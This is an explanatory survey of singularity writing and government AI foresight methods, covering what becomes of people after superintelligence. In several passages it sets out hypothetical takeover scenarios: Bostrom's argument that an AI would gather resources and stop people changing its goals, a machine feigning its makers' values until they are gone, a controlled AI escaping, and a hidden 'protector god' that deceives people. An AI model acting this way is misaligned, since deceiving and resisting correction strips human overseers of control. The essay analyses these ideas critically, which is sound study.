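# Life after machine superintelligence: what public foresight and the singularity literature say about the human role

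## What do singularity, superintelligence and foresight mean?

A technological singularity is a supposed point in history after which machines more capable than people drive change so fast, or in such strange directions, that people can no longer predict what comes next. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century. Three kinds of writing are now relevant to life after that point: the singularity literature, the scenario exercises that governments and research groups prepare for officials and the public, and the long-range economic projections that finance ministries use to set budgets. A futurist and a budget office writing about AI in 2050 can be making quite different kinds of claim.

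### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most cognitive tasks about as well as people, but definitions vary. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of AI researchers conducted in 2012 and 2013. The two philosophers kept the term "AGI" out of the questionnaire because it would have tied them to one camp. They asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. One expert replied that they couldn't say what a typical human was, and Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they might have done better to specify what they meant by "most". Many professions also involve manual work, so a system could count as AGI in the cognitive sense without meeting this definition.

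Superintelligence, following Bostrom's definition, is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it does only one thing. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, use a stricter test by comparing the machine with large organisations of people, such as a ministry or a drug company, which can already do much that no individual can. They also warn that a superintelligence need not be omnipotent, and that nobody can be certain it would cure ageing or restore the climate.

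AGI and superintelligence are levels of capability. An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI improving AI, and it is one way of getting from AGI to superintelligence. Engineers might also reach superintelligence slowly, through ordinary research.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the explosion its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He was not the first to see the possibility. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to a 1951 text in which Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip people before long and eventually to take control, and to an earlier paper of Good's own from 1959. The 1965 argument runs as follows:

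1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Its successors could do the same in their turn, so machine intelligence would shoot ahead and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

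Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so the proviso in the last step matters a good deal.

The fourth step is the weakest. A machine that designs better than people do will produce some improvement, but the first three steps don't establish how large later improvements will be. Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist who defends the argument, states the missing condition by analogy with a nuclear chain reaction: each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each triggers an average of 0.9 more, the first leads to ten in total, including itself, and the process dies out; at 1.1, it keeps growing until it meets some physical limit. Whether real AI research exceeds this threshold is a separate dispute.

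The speed of an intelligence explosion also depends on what the machines are improving. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates three feedback loops, in which AI improves its own software, the design of chips, or the production of chips. The software loop has the shortest delays because the only delay is training new models. The production loop takes longer because it depends on factories. An explosion that needed all three loops would give people far more time to notice it than one that needed only software.

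### Two meanings of "singularity"

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, made a claim about the limits of prediction that Good had not. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge argued that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while people solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can run "what if" experiments in their heads. A mind that ran such experiments much faster still would, he argued, differ from us as radically as we differ from other animals, and the rules by which people now anticipate events would stop applying. He listed AI as one route to this point, along with computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

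Vinge borrowed the word "singularity". The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever-accelerating technology and an approaching "singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered greater-than-human intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he thought, there would be only a glut of technical riches.

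The futurist Ray Kurzweil uses "singularity" in a sense closer to von Neumann's remark. In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) describes a future period in which technological change becomes so rapid that it transforms human life irreversibly. Extending current trends, he estimates that the rate of basic technical innovation doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will hold about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. He expects the curve of progress to become nearly vertical before mid-century. Growth would remain finite and continuous, but it would look like a rupture to people who have not merged with their machines.

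In the strict sense, a singularity is growth that reaches infinity at a finite time. Under exponential growth, a quantity *x* grows at a constant proportional rate, *dx/dt = kx*, and is still finite at every date. Under hyperbolic growth, the proportional rate rises with the quantity, for instance *dx/dt = kx²*. The solution is *x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t)*, which goes to infinity at *t = 1/(kx₀)*. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so if the first takes a year, the whole infinite series takes two. Genewein and colleagues note that AI which speeds up AI research could in principle produce this kind of growth, and that people now say "singularity" even when growth is only exponential. They add that in finite natural systems, friction usually turns such growth into an S-curve long before the critical date.

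The two usages have opposite consequences for anyone who wants to describe what comes afterwards, and Vinge's, the limit of prediction, is the one that causes trouble for planners. Yudkowsky sorts the field into three schools (accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion) and points out that their strong versions contradict one another, although the modest versions are mutually supportive. Someone who extends today's computing trends to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, assumes that prediction still works there, contrary to the strong event-horizon view. They also assume that progress keeps its old pace when the researchers are no longer human, contrary to the strong explosion view.

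### AI in late 2026

By autumn 2026 AI systems had produced a proof about the equations of fluid flow (a finite-time blowup in the forced Navier–Stokes problem) and a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many in a formal language that a computer can check. Genewein and colleagues list these cases along with a 500,000-line program that AI translated from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel that a system found, validated and drafted repairs for. Much of this evidence comes from the developers' own reports, and the most impressive runs are expensive. None of it amounts to AGI by the definition above. But many of the largest AI organisations now treat AGI as a target for the next decade, and the use of AI to automate AI research, the loop in Good's argument, has begun on a small scale. Genewein and colleagues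 leave open whether AI will be a "normal technology", no more disruptive than the internet. They argue that even if the best systems stopped improving, falling costs would spread present abilities widely enough to affect jobs, education and politics. Governments therefore have reason to plan without first deciding whether superintelligence is coming.

### Forecast, projection and foresight

A forecast is a statement of what will happen, with a probability or a central estimate. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, for example, the median respondent gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. A forecast can turn out to be wrong. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody built one. Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived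 before 2005 or after 2030, and about four years of that period remain. The survey figures also deserve some caution because only 170 of 549 people answered, and the largest group of them had attended a conference devoted to building AGI.

A projection is a calculation of what follows if stated assumptions hold. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors from the past decade: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. Ten more years at that rate would multiply the world's effective computing power by 10 billion. They do not say that this will happen. The result depends on the assumptions, and the obvious one to question is that investment will keep rising. Without that growth, the cost of a fixed AI task would still fall at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a job costing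 $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten.

Foresight is the structured study of several possible futures in order to prepare for them, without saying which will happen. A scenario is a coherent account of one such future. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, told an audience of computing professionals to work out several credible scenarios rather than rely on a single grand projection, and he admitted that even these would not cover every surprise. Two years later he applied the method to the failure of his own prediction. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, supposed that nobody ever learns to write the software for machine intelligence. Large automation projects collapse, demand for faster chips disappears, and by 2040 people are living in an "Age of Failed Dreams". Vinge then describes three long-term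 futures that could follow. In "A Return to MADness", the nuclear standoff of the Cold War comes back. In "The Golden Age", population declines peacefully and everyone comes to have a high standard of living. In "The Wheel of Time", disasters and recoveries repeat in a cycle.

None of the three is a prediction, so we can't judge them by whether they came true, but we can judge whether they are useful. Vinge looked for measures that would help in most of them, and chose research into longer healthy life and self-sufficient settlements in space. He also listed symptoms by which people could recognise the Age of Failed Dreams as it approached. One was that writing software would remain the job of software engineers. The half-million-line conversion of 2026 is evidence against that symptom.

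Practitioners of foresight often sort futures into four classes. Possible futures are all those that might conceivably happen. Plausible futures fit what people now know about how the world works, and probable futures are the ones people expect from present trends. A preferred future is one that somebody wants, and it may not be likely. In his talk, Vinge ruled out faster-than-light travel from the start, which narrowed the possible futures toward the plausible ones. His scenarios also show how easily plausible, probable and preferred futures can differ. He judged the Wheel of Time much more plausible than the Golden Age, although the Golden Age would plainly be the better one to live in. He still regarded the singularity, which appears in none of his three scenarios, as the most likely outcome short of catastrophe.

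### Scenarios beyond the limit of prediction

In the same talk, Vinge said that events after the singularity are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm", which makes long-term thinking about them impractical almost by definition. He therefore spent the evening on futures without a singularity, but a government that wants to prepare for a singularity cannot do that. The central difficulty is that if the singularity is the limit of prediction, it is unclear how a scenario set after it can be useful.

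One reply is that the limit is less absolute than it sounds. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did. Vinge's answer, which Hanson (1998) quoted on a mailing list in *Singularity*, reduced the claim to two points: superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years' progress, and progress after that would be "qualitatively less understandable" than before. This claim is much weaker than saying that such progress would be unimaginable. In the same debate, Finney (1998) remarked that ants can predict some of what people do without any grasp of human thought. Similarly, a spectator who cannot guess a single move of a strong chess program can still confidently predict that it will beat an amateur. Kurzweil goes further and holds that people have enough power of abstraction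 to make meaningful statements about life after the singularity.

These replies support only broad claims. The chess spectator knows who will win because the rules define winning and both players want to win. Nobody can know the equivalent about a superintelligence without knowing its goals, and a scenario about human work or income after the singularity usually has to assume what those goals are.

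Another reply is that scenarios are useful in the years before the event. Vinge himself compared the singularity to an avalanche that small things set off, and thought people could choose some of the initial conditions. How much this helps depends on how fast the change happens. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he distinguished a soft takeoff, which lasts years and whose start and end people might dispute, from a hard takeoff, which takes perhaps under 100 hours and comes with no obvious warning. Officials could compare events with their scenarios and change course during a soft takeoff, but in a hard one they would have to rely on whatever they had arranged beforehand. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a series of transformative changes may be a better picture than a single step, which would give people several chances to revise their plans.

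A scenario can also test what people want, and it doesn't have to be probable to do so. It is worth asking whether anyone would accept a comfortable life in which machines make every important decision, even if nobody can say how likely that life is. Turning the answer into policy is harder, because it requires some idea of which present choices lead to such a life. Vinge also saw this difficulty, writing that with an avalanche it may not be clear what the right nudge is.

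## What do writers on the singularity say becomes of people?

Vinge declined to describe life after the singularity. Other writers have described it, and they disagree about whether people will still have a role. Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines, while the roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to replace them. Robin Hanson pictures people as a retired minority living on investments. Nick Bostrom has written one book about how a single power might come to control the world and another about a world where people no longer need to do anything. The philosopher John Danaher wrote about the second subject before him.

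All these books mix argument with invention, and readers can easily mistake a vivid invention for a finding. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, the historian Bess (2020) tells of an android called Tóngzhì that outgrows its body, becomes a cloud of intelligence spread through the material world, and lives peacefully beside people. Bess points out that the machine could equally have turned malicious or actively kind or, perhaps more likely, ignored people as they ignore the bacteria in their gut. The premise is consistent with all these endings, and favouring one requires a further assumption about the machine's goals or its makers.

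### People who merge with machines

Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines organ by organ. According to the physicist Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), he predicts that microscopic robots and other devices will replace the digestive and hormonal systems, the blood and the heart by the early 2030s. People would then upgrade their skeletons, skin and brains over the next two decades. They would keep the look and emotional importance of the human body but be able to change its appearance at will. The early 2030s are only a few years away, and medicine in 2026 has nothing close to the replacements he predicts.

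Moravec thought even this would leave people with too much biology. He dismissed a genetically engineered superhuman as "a second-rate kind of robot", because cells can build only what proteins allow. He preferred uploading, which means copying a mind into software, and in *Mind Children* (1988) he imagined the operation. A robot surgeon scans a thin layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that behaves the same way. The patient switches between the tissue and the program. Once the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and starts on the next layer, until the skull is empty and the mind runs on a computer.

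The surgery is imagined, but Moravec argues for the principle behind it, that a person is a pattern of activity and can survive a change in the matter that carries it. Critics usually object that a scanner that left the brain intact would produce a program with all the patient's memories, while the patient would still be lying on the table with no reason to think they had moved into the program. Replacing the brain layer by layer makes this problem harder to see but does not obviously solve it.

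Merging also depends on timing. Tegmark reports that most AI researchers and neuroscientists expect engineers to reach superintelligence without copying the brain, and he compares uploading to mechanical birds. Engineers built a working one only in 2011, more than a century after the Wright brothers flew, and airlines had no use for it. Developers built the AI systems of 2026 by training software on data, without brain scans, which fits that expectation. If machines pass human ability first, people can merge with them only if the machines, or whoever controls them, allow it.

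Even a successful merger may leave little of the original person. Suppose the machine part of someone's mind equals the biological part at first and doubles every year. After ten years it is 1,024 times larger, and biology makes up less than 0.1 per cent of the whole. Kurzweil accepts this and still calls the result human, because it grew out of human civilisation. But a fully artificial mind could count as human by the same standard, so his position is hard to distinguish from Moravec's.

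### People succeeded by their machines

Moravec held that intelligent machines would be humanity's children in every sense that matters. He argued that human culture already passes from mind to mind without genes, and that it will no longer need biological people once machines can carry and extend it by themselves. People would live off the machines' labour for a while. Then the machines would go their own way, while "we, their aged parents, silently fade away".

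Tegmark imagines such an ending, in which every person receives a lovable robotic child that learns from them and adopts their values. A worldwide one-child policy phases people out so gently that the last generation thinks itself the luckiest ever. A strict one-child rule halves each generation, so 8 billion people would take 33 generations, or about a thousand years, to shrink to one person. He suspects that the policy might not be necessary. Birth rates are already below replacement in countries such as Japan and Germany, and people with endless entertainment might not bother to have children.

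The robotic children are Tegmark's invention, but Moravec does have to defend the claim that machines would inherit human values along with human knowledge. The comparison with parents doesn't establish it. Human children share their parents' biology and upbringing, while a machine might share neither and could pretend to share its makers' values until they were gone. Tegmark points out that over billions of years this future differs from violent conquest only in how the last generations of people feel about it.

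Moravec himself supplied a good counterexample, which Tegmark adapts. People run a computer program they received by radio from another civilisation. It turns out to be a self-improving AI, which covers the planets with factories and captures all the Sun's energy. The last humans die believing that they have at least made way for something magnificent. But their successor is a computer virus, which built everything to power antennas that broadcast the same program to the next civilisation.

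### A retired minority living on investments

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) keeps people alive but takes them out of the economy. An "em" is an emulation, a computer model of a particular person's brain that is detailed enough to think and behave as that person would. Hanson assumes that engineers learn to make ems cheaply before they can build human-level AI in any other way. He then applies ordinary economics, physics and sociology to the result:

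1. An employer can copy a good worker like a file, so the supply of labour grows as fast as factories can make computers.
2. Competition among copies pushes their wages down towards the cost of the hardware they run on.
3. Biological people cannot live on such a wage, so they stop working.
4. Employers copy only the most productive workers, and most ems therefore descend from fewer than a thousand people.
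5. With labour no longer scarce, the economy doubles every month or so, where today it takes about fifteen years.

A typical em would think about a thousand times faster than a person. Hanson expects the whole era to last perhaps a year or two by the calendar, which the ems would experience as a thousand years or more. Biological people would mostly live far from the hot, crowded em cities and draw their income from land, shares and other property they owned when the era began. An investment that kept pace with an economy doubling every month would grow 4,096-fold in a year, so a small stake could support a comfortable retirement. Someone with no stake would depend on charity or the state.

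All this depends on the ems respecting human property. Hanson argues that they would, because they would need the same property laws to deal with one another. Working people today could take pensioners' savings but seldom try, partly because doing so would endanger their own. Tegmark doubts that property law would protect people in one of his own scenarios, where they live alongside superintelligent AIs. The AIs there need nothing from people and do every job better, so he sees no reason for them to respect human property. Kurzweil has suggested that AIs would respect humans for having created them. Tegmark answers that human genes made people, and people still defeat the purpose of those genes with birth control. The machines could also get land without stealing it, by persuading people to sell it a little at a time for luxuries or for a cure for a sick child.

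Hanson's partial reply is that his ems are copies of human minds, with human habits of loyalty and law, so their promises are worth more than an alien intelligence's. But this helps only if emulation comes first, and Tegmark says only a minority of AI researchers and neuroscientists expect that. Property law would also have to survive a thousand years or more of em politics for people to stay rich through two human years. Tegmark notes elsewhere that most organisations fall apart within years or decades.

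Hanson presents the book as a forecast of what would happen if its main assumption were true, and he doesn't recommend the outcome. His argument about wages follows fairly directly from cheap copying. His chapters on how ems would sleep, mate and choose their friends depend on many more guesses, and each guess makes the whole picture less likely to be right.

### People under one dominant system

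Competition never stops in Hanson's world. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers how it might end. He uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could be a democratic world government, a dictator or a machine. His argument that a machine might fill the role, and that people might not survive it, has four main steps:

1. One project moves so far ahead in AI that it could take control of the world before anyone catches up. Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage.
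2. A system's intelligence says little about its goals.
3. Almost any goal gives a system reasons to gather resources, to keep itself running and to stop people from changing the goal.
4. A system with a decisive advantage, and a goal that leaves out human welfare, would therefore take what people need to live.

Tegmark illustrates the second step with computer tournaments in "losing chess", where programs about as clever as ordinary chess programs compete to lose. Bostrom's illustration, from 2003, is an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips. It kills people because their atoms are useful, not out of ill will. The example is deliberately silly, and Bostrom never offered it as a prediction.

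The first step depends on speed. In Bostrom's model, the rate at which a system's intelligence *I* improves equals the effort going into improvement, *O* (he calls it optimisation power), divided by the difficulty of further progress, *R* (recalcitrance):

*dI/dt = O/R*

While people do the work, the effort applied to improving the AI (*O*) depends on how many researchers a project can hire. Once the AI does most of the work, *O* rises with the AI's intelligence (*I*). If *O = cI* and the difficulty of improving the system (*R*) stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially and doubles every *R* ln 2 / *c*. If *R* rises in proportion to *I*, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows linearly. Bostrom gives reasons why *R* could rise or fall near human level, so the formula clarifies the disagreement but doesn't settle it.

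A slow takeoff would undermine the argument, because rivals would have time to catch up. Tegmark gives an economic reason to expect some delay. If the first human-level AI costs $1 million for each hour of human work it replaces, its owners will keep paying human programmers to improve it. The explosion starts only when the machine becomes cheaper than the programmers. Genewein and colleagues describe costs falling fourfold each year. At that rate, the cost would take about ten years to fall from $1 million an hour to $1, and competitors would be selling similar systems long before then. This delay would not occur if the first human-level AI were cheap from the start.

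Physics also limits how closely one mind could control a planet. Tegmark calculates that a signal takes about a tenth of a second to travel across the Earth and back. For a small AI that performs an operation every billionth of a second, the wait would feel like four months. A planetary ruler would have to leave most decisions to local systems and, like its makers before it, find a way to keep powerful subordinates loyal. This would not protect people, since local machines could be as indifferent to them as a central one. The fate of people under a singleton still depends mainly on its goals, so Bostrom devotes much of the book to how designers might choose and instil them.

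### Tegmark's twelve outcomes

Tegmark describes twelve outcomes for the next several thousand years, chosen to cover the range of hopes and fears he had heard from researchers. In four of them (egalitarian utopia, 1984, reversion and self-destruction), no superintelligence coexists with people in the long run.

| Outcome | Who holds power | Do humans survive? | What humans do |
|---|---|---|---|
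| Libertarian utopia | Many superintelligent AIs, under laws that protect only property | Yes, at least for some time | Live on income from land sales, merge with machines, or stay in human-only zones |
| Benevolent dictator | One AI, openly | Yes | Enjoy leisure in sectors devoted to art, learning, religion or pleasure |
| Egalitarian utopia | Humans | Yes | Invent, create and share freely on a guaranteed income |
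| Gatekeeper | Humans, except that one AI stops them building a superintelligence | Yes, though the AI would not prevent their extinction | Run their own affairs with limited technology |
| Protector god | One AI, in secret | Yes | Make most of their own decisions, unaware of the AI's help |
| Enslaved god | Whoever controls the AI | Yes, unless the controllers fail or the AI escapes | Anything from comfort to servitude |
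| Conquerors | AIs | No | Nothing |
| Descendants | AIs | No, they die out gradually | Raise robotic children and live well to the end |
| Zookeeper | One AI | Some do | Live as exhibits, with food, safety and some amusement |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state | Yes | Obey, without advanced AI research |
| Reversion | Nobody, once the AI that arranged it has destroyed itself | About 100 million do | Farm, fish and hunt with early medieval tools |
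| Self-destruction | Nobody | No | Nothing |

"Utopia" is a somewhat misleading name for these scenarios. In the libertarian utopia, the law protects only property, so nothing prevents poverty or cruelty, and someone who owned an uploaded copy of an enemy could legally torture it. The egalitarian utopia comes from Marshall Brain's novel *Manna* (2003), in which robots make goods from free designs. Tegmark thinks this scenario is unstable, because Brain never explains why people who keep improving their technology don't eventually build a superintelligence.

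Tegmark thinks some AI researchers aim by default for the outcome he calls the enslaved god, which combines advanced technology with human control. Controllers who fear that the AI will escape can safely use only inventions that they understand and can build themselves. They also have to govern themselves well for thousands of years. A single leader is efficient but may turn corrupt, and rules of succession are fragile. Leaders may let the AI reshape their values if they are too open to outside influence, but they will not learn if they are too closed. If rival groups each control a superintelligence, whichever believes itself ahead has a motive to strike first. Tegmark adds that the arrangement may be slavery if the AI is conscious.

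Most of the twelve scenarios are stories, and Tegmark attaches no probabilities to them. He argues more directly about self-destruction. He thinks the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear war is very probably higher than one in a thousand, and even at that rate the chance of at least one war in 10,000 years is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.995%. This calculation makes the large assumption that the risk stays the same every year. It also gives the chance of war, not extinction, and Tegmark says most scientists guess that some people would survive.

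*Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) charts the answers of the first 14,866 people to respond to questions including whether superintelligence should exist, who should control it, whether they would want an AI helper to be conscious, and which of the twelve outcomes they preferred. Anyone who followed the link could take part, and people interested in the book were the most likely to do so, so the sample's size does not make it representative of the public.

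*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), written for the Future of Life Institute, condenses each outcome to a sentence or two, and the survey page directs people to it for a quick description. It describes reversion as a return to a pre-technological society in the style of the Amish. In Tegmark's book, the return begins with an engineered pandemic that kills most of humanity, including everyone who knows any science. A respondent who chose reversion after reading only the summary would be choosing something much milder than what the book describes. Tegmark found no agreement among his friends and colleagues on which outcome was best, and people who liked one usually disliked something about it.

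### The purpose problem

In Tegmark's benevolent dictator scenario, the machines are safe, everyone shares the wealth and nobody has to work, but Tegmark still expects many people to find their lives pleasant but meaningless. They have no reason to do research, because the AI already has the answers, or to make anything useful, because they can ask for it. He compares them with a character in Julian Barnes's *A History of the World in 10½ Chapters* (1989), who spends ages in a heaven that grants every desire, tires of golf, food and sex with celebrities, and asks to be annihilated.

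One bored character in a novel proves little about anyone else. The argument for expecting such boredom runs as follows:

1. People do many things in order to bring about some result.
2. Machines can bring about the same results better and with less trouble.
3. So nobody needs a person's effort to get those results.
4. So wanting a result no longer gives a person a reason to make the effort.

The conclusion holds only for results we can describe without mentioning who produced them. A kitchen is clean whoever cleaned it, but someone who sends a robot to run a marathon can't say they have run it themselves. The dispute is about how many of people's reasons for acting depend on doing the thing themselves, and whether those reasons are enough to fill a life.

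Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) goes further than most discussions of automation by imagining that people have solved the problems of AI safety and politics and possess every technology that physics allows. Bostrom assumes this outcome and does not predict it. If machines took over only paid work, people would be redundant only in a shallow sense, because they could still raise children, study, exercise and choose their own furniture. Under deep redundancy, these activities lose their practical point too. A drug gives the benefits of exercise, a machine installs knowledge in the brain, and software picks furniture that people like better than anything they would have found themselves. *Manna* has a milder version, in which a brain implant puts the owner's body through a hard workout while the owner watches a film. Someone with that implant might still run for enjoyment, but would no longer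 need to run for their health.

Bostrom says people in such a world could have more pleasure than anyone has now, and could take it in things worth appreciating, such as beauty, understanding and friendship. He grants that they may still have no purpose. But he says people can also do some things for their own sake, as a child plays, and can give themselves artificial purposes by adopting goals that require their own effort. For example, visitors to the "knowledge sector" run by Tegmark's dictator can ask it to withhold a beautiful idea and lead them close enough to discover it for themselves.

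Bostrom's last defence, and the most direct reply to the argument, appeals to ties between people. Someone may want a friend to write the speech for her wedding, or may have promised a dying parent to keep up a family ritual. A better speech from a machine would not give her what she wanted, so step 2 fails. People already have purposes like these and don't need to invent them to pass the time. But the purposes last only as long as people care who did what, and Bostrom's world also contains technology for changing desires. A person there could stop wanting her friend's speech as easily as she could get a better one, so the purpose survives only if people choose not to change such wishes.

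Danaher, in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), argues that work is worse than most people admit: employers hold too much power over employees, jobs are increasingly insecure, and work takes over the rest of life. He therefore welcomes the end of work, but he worries about automation spreading further. If machines also make the discoveries and solve the moral and practical problems, he argues, people will receive the benefits without doing much good themselves, and will lose their connection to achievements that matter beyond their own minds.

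Danaher considers two responses. One is to merge with machines and keep competing with them, roughly as Kurzweil proposes. He sees the attraction, because people would keep making a difference to the world, but he thinks the technology is uncertain and might tie people more closely to competitive work just when they could escape it. The other, which he prefers, is what he calls a virtual utopia, a life built around activities with no great stakes outside themselves, such as games, sports and crafts. Despite the name, it need not involve headsets or simulations.

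He draws on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer who only wanted the ball in the hole would carry it there. The rules forbid the efficient method, and the player accepts them because they make the game possible. A machine that can always sink the ball therefore gives a golfer no reason to stop playing. Chess offers some evidence for this, since people still play seriously and admire good players, even though machines have moved far out of human reach since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. However, today's chess players also have other things in their lives that depend on them, so their enthusiasm can't show whether games would satisfy people who found satisfaction in nothing else.

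Danaher expects readers to object that such a life is fake, as in Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that supplies any experience a person wants. He replies that players in his utopia are not deceived, because they know they are playing, and the other players and the skills they learn are real. Tegmark says that everyone under the benevolent dictator would know there was "no true challenge". On Danaher's view this is mistaken, because a difficult climb is still difficult when nothing depends on reaching the top.

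This answers the complaint about difficulty better than it answers the wish to be needed. A nurse may value her work because patients would be worse off without her, and no game can replace that. Bostrom's ties between people help somewhat, since she can still matter to those who want her in particular, but their health won't depend on her. Two of Tegmark's outcomes address this larger kind of purpose. The protector god lets people believe that their efforts decide what happens, so it must hide the truth from them. The gatekeeper prevents the technology that would solve people's problems, so a nurse still saves lives but also loses patients whom a superintelligence could have cured.

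## How is a policy scenario about superhuman AI made?

Tegmark chose his twelve outcomes himself, and another writer could have chosen others. Officials who test a policy against a scenario need to explain why they picked it, so government foresight teams usually follow a procedure they can write down. The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which works for the government's chief scientific adviser, has used such a procedure twice for AI, building five scenarios in 2023 and replacing them with five new ones in June 2026.

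### The GO-Science method

GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) explains how the 2023 set came about. The team worked quickly, to be ready for the UK's AI Safety Summit that November, and consulted more than 70 experts from universities, industry and government departments. The work had four stages:

1. The team listed 27 uncertain features of AI's future, such as whether models would be open to everyone. It grouped them into five critical uncertainties, meaning factors that are both important and hard to predict: capability, ownership and access, safety, level of use, and geopolitics.
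2. For each factor, it described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. On capability, the low extreme was a system that only answers requests under human oversight, and the high extreme was an early AGI that can set its own goals.
3. Five factors with two outcomes each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team tested every outcome against every other and removed the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent. Thirteen remained, and a vote among experts helped to pick the final five.
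4. The team wrote a full story for each of the five. It also replaced the two extremes with scores from 1 to 5, because it regarded the either-or choice as unrealistic.

The experts voted for diverse and interesting scenarios, not the likeliest ones. Half of the 32 combinations had high global cooperation, but none of the final five scenarios scores above 3 out of 5 for it. GO-Science had left out largely benign futures because most of its experts thought a good outcome would need new policies, which the scenarios were not allowed to contain.

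GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) keeps the method and most of the factors. Its main change is to add labour displacement as a sixth factor, because the old set did not separate how widely people use AI from how AI affects their jobs. It also adds a more favourable scenario for balance. Scoring six factors from 1 to 5 allows 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, and GO-Science explains only in general terms that it used research and expert judgement to narrow them down.

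Under the new scoring, a 1 for capability still means AI substantially better than that of 2026, and a 1 for adoption still means widespread use. Only one of the five scenarios scores 5 for capability, with AI that outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and no other scenario comes close to superintelligence.

### A small morphological analysis

The third stage uses morphological analysis, which lists every combination of outcomes on several axes and removes those that contradict themselves. An invented example with three yes-or-no questions about 2030 shows how it works.

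| Can AI finish long projects alone? | Do firms hand it whole projects? | Has it replaced most office workers? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Keep: AI is a useful assistant |
| No | No | Yes | Discard: nobody would be left to do the long projects |
| No | Yes | No | Discard: the projects would fail and firms would take them back |
| No | Yes | Yes | Discard, for both of these reasons |
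| Yes | No | No | Keep: law or custom keeps people involved |
| Yes | No | Yes | Keep: a few people check work that many used to do |
| Yes | Yes | No | Keep: firms expand and hire people for new roles |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Keep: AI does most office work |

An analyst can rule out rows by finding pairs of outcomes that conflict, instead of judging all eight rows separately. AI that can't finish long projects conflicts with both firms handing projects over and mass replacement. When every axis has two outcomes, each excluded pair removes a quarter of the combinations, which here is two rows. The two excluded pairs have one row in common, so together they remove three rows and leave five. Among GO-Science's 32 combinations, a single excluded pair would remove eight.

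AI can finish long projects in four of the five remaining rows. This count reflects only which combinations the analyst accepted, so it doesn't mean that such AI is 80% likely.

The discards are also less certain than they look, because they depend on beliefs about how firms behave. If a firm might keep giving projects to an unreliable system because it is cheap, the third row would stay in the table. Software can apply such beliefs more consistently, but people still have to supply them. The Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 technical synopsis of results* (2025) starts from a table of judgements about how strongly each outcome influences the others. A program then searches 4.05 million possible worlds in 2040 and finds only a very small number that could last.

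### The CFG method

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used the same technique for *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, whose content it finalized in April 2025. It began with 25 factors and kept nine, each phrased as a yes-or-no question with a threshold. For example, the answer on automated AI research is yes once AI agents can make the whole research process at least three times faster. The nine questions give 512 possible combinations of answers.

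CFG tried to keep factors that were fairly independent of one another and dropped those that mainly cause or result from the rest. It dropped job loss because that depends largely on how autonomous AI systems are. GO-Science, by contrast, gave labour displacement its own axis in 2026. Two of its scenarios have equally capable AI but very different effects on employment, which illustrates that capability alone doesn't determine what happens to work. In CFG's framework, a difference in employment has to follow from another factor.

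CFG published some of its reasons for discarding combinations, and they vary in strength:

- **Contradiction.** In one discarded combination, a single developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors, the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, and no international agreement exists. An American front-runner can't meet both conditions. A joint international project could be ahead of both countries, but it would need an agreement.
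- **Implausibility.** CFG ruled out an all-out race between the American and Chinese governments before AI research is automated, because it thought AI would not be a high enough security priority. This is more doubtful, since governments might start racing because they expect automated research soon.
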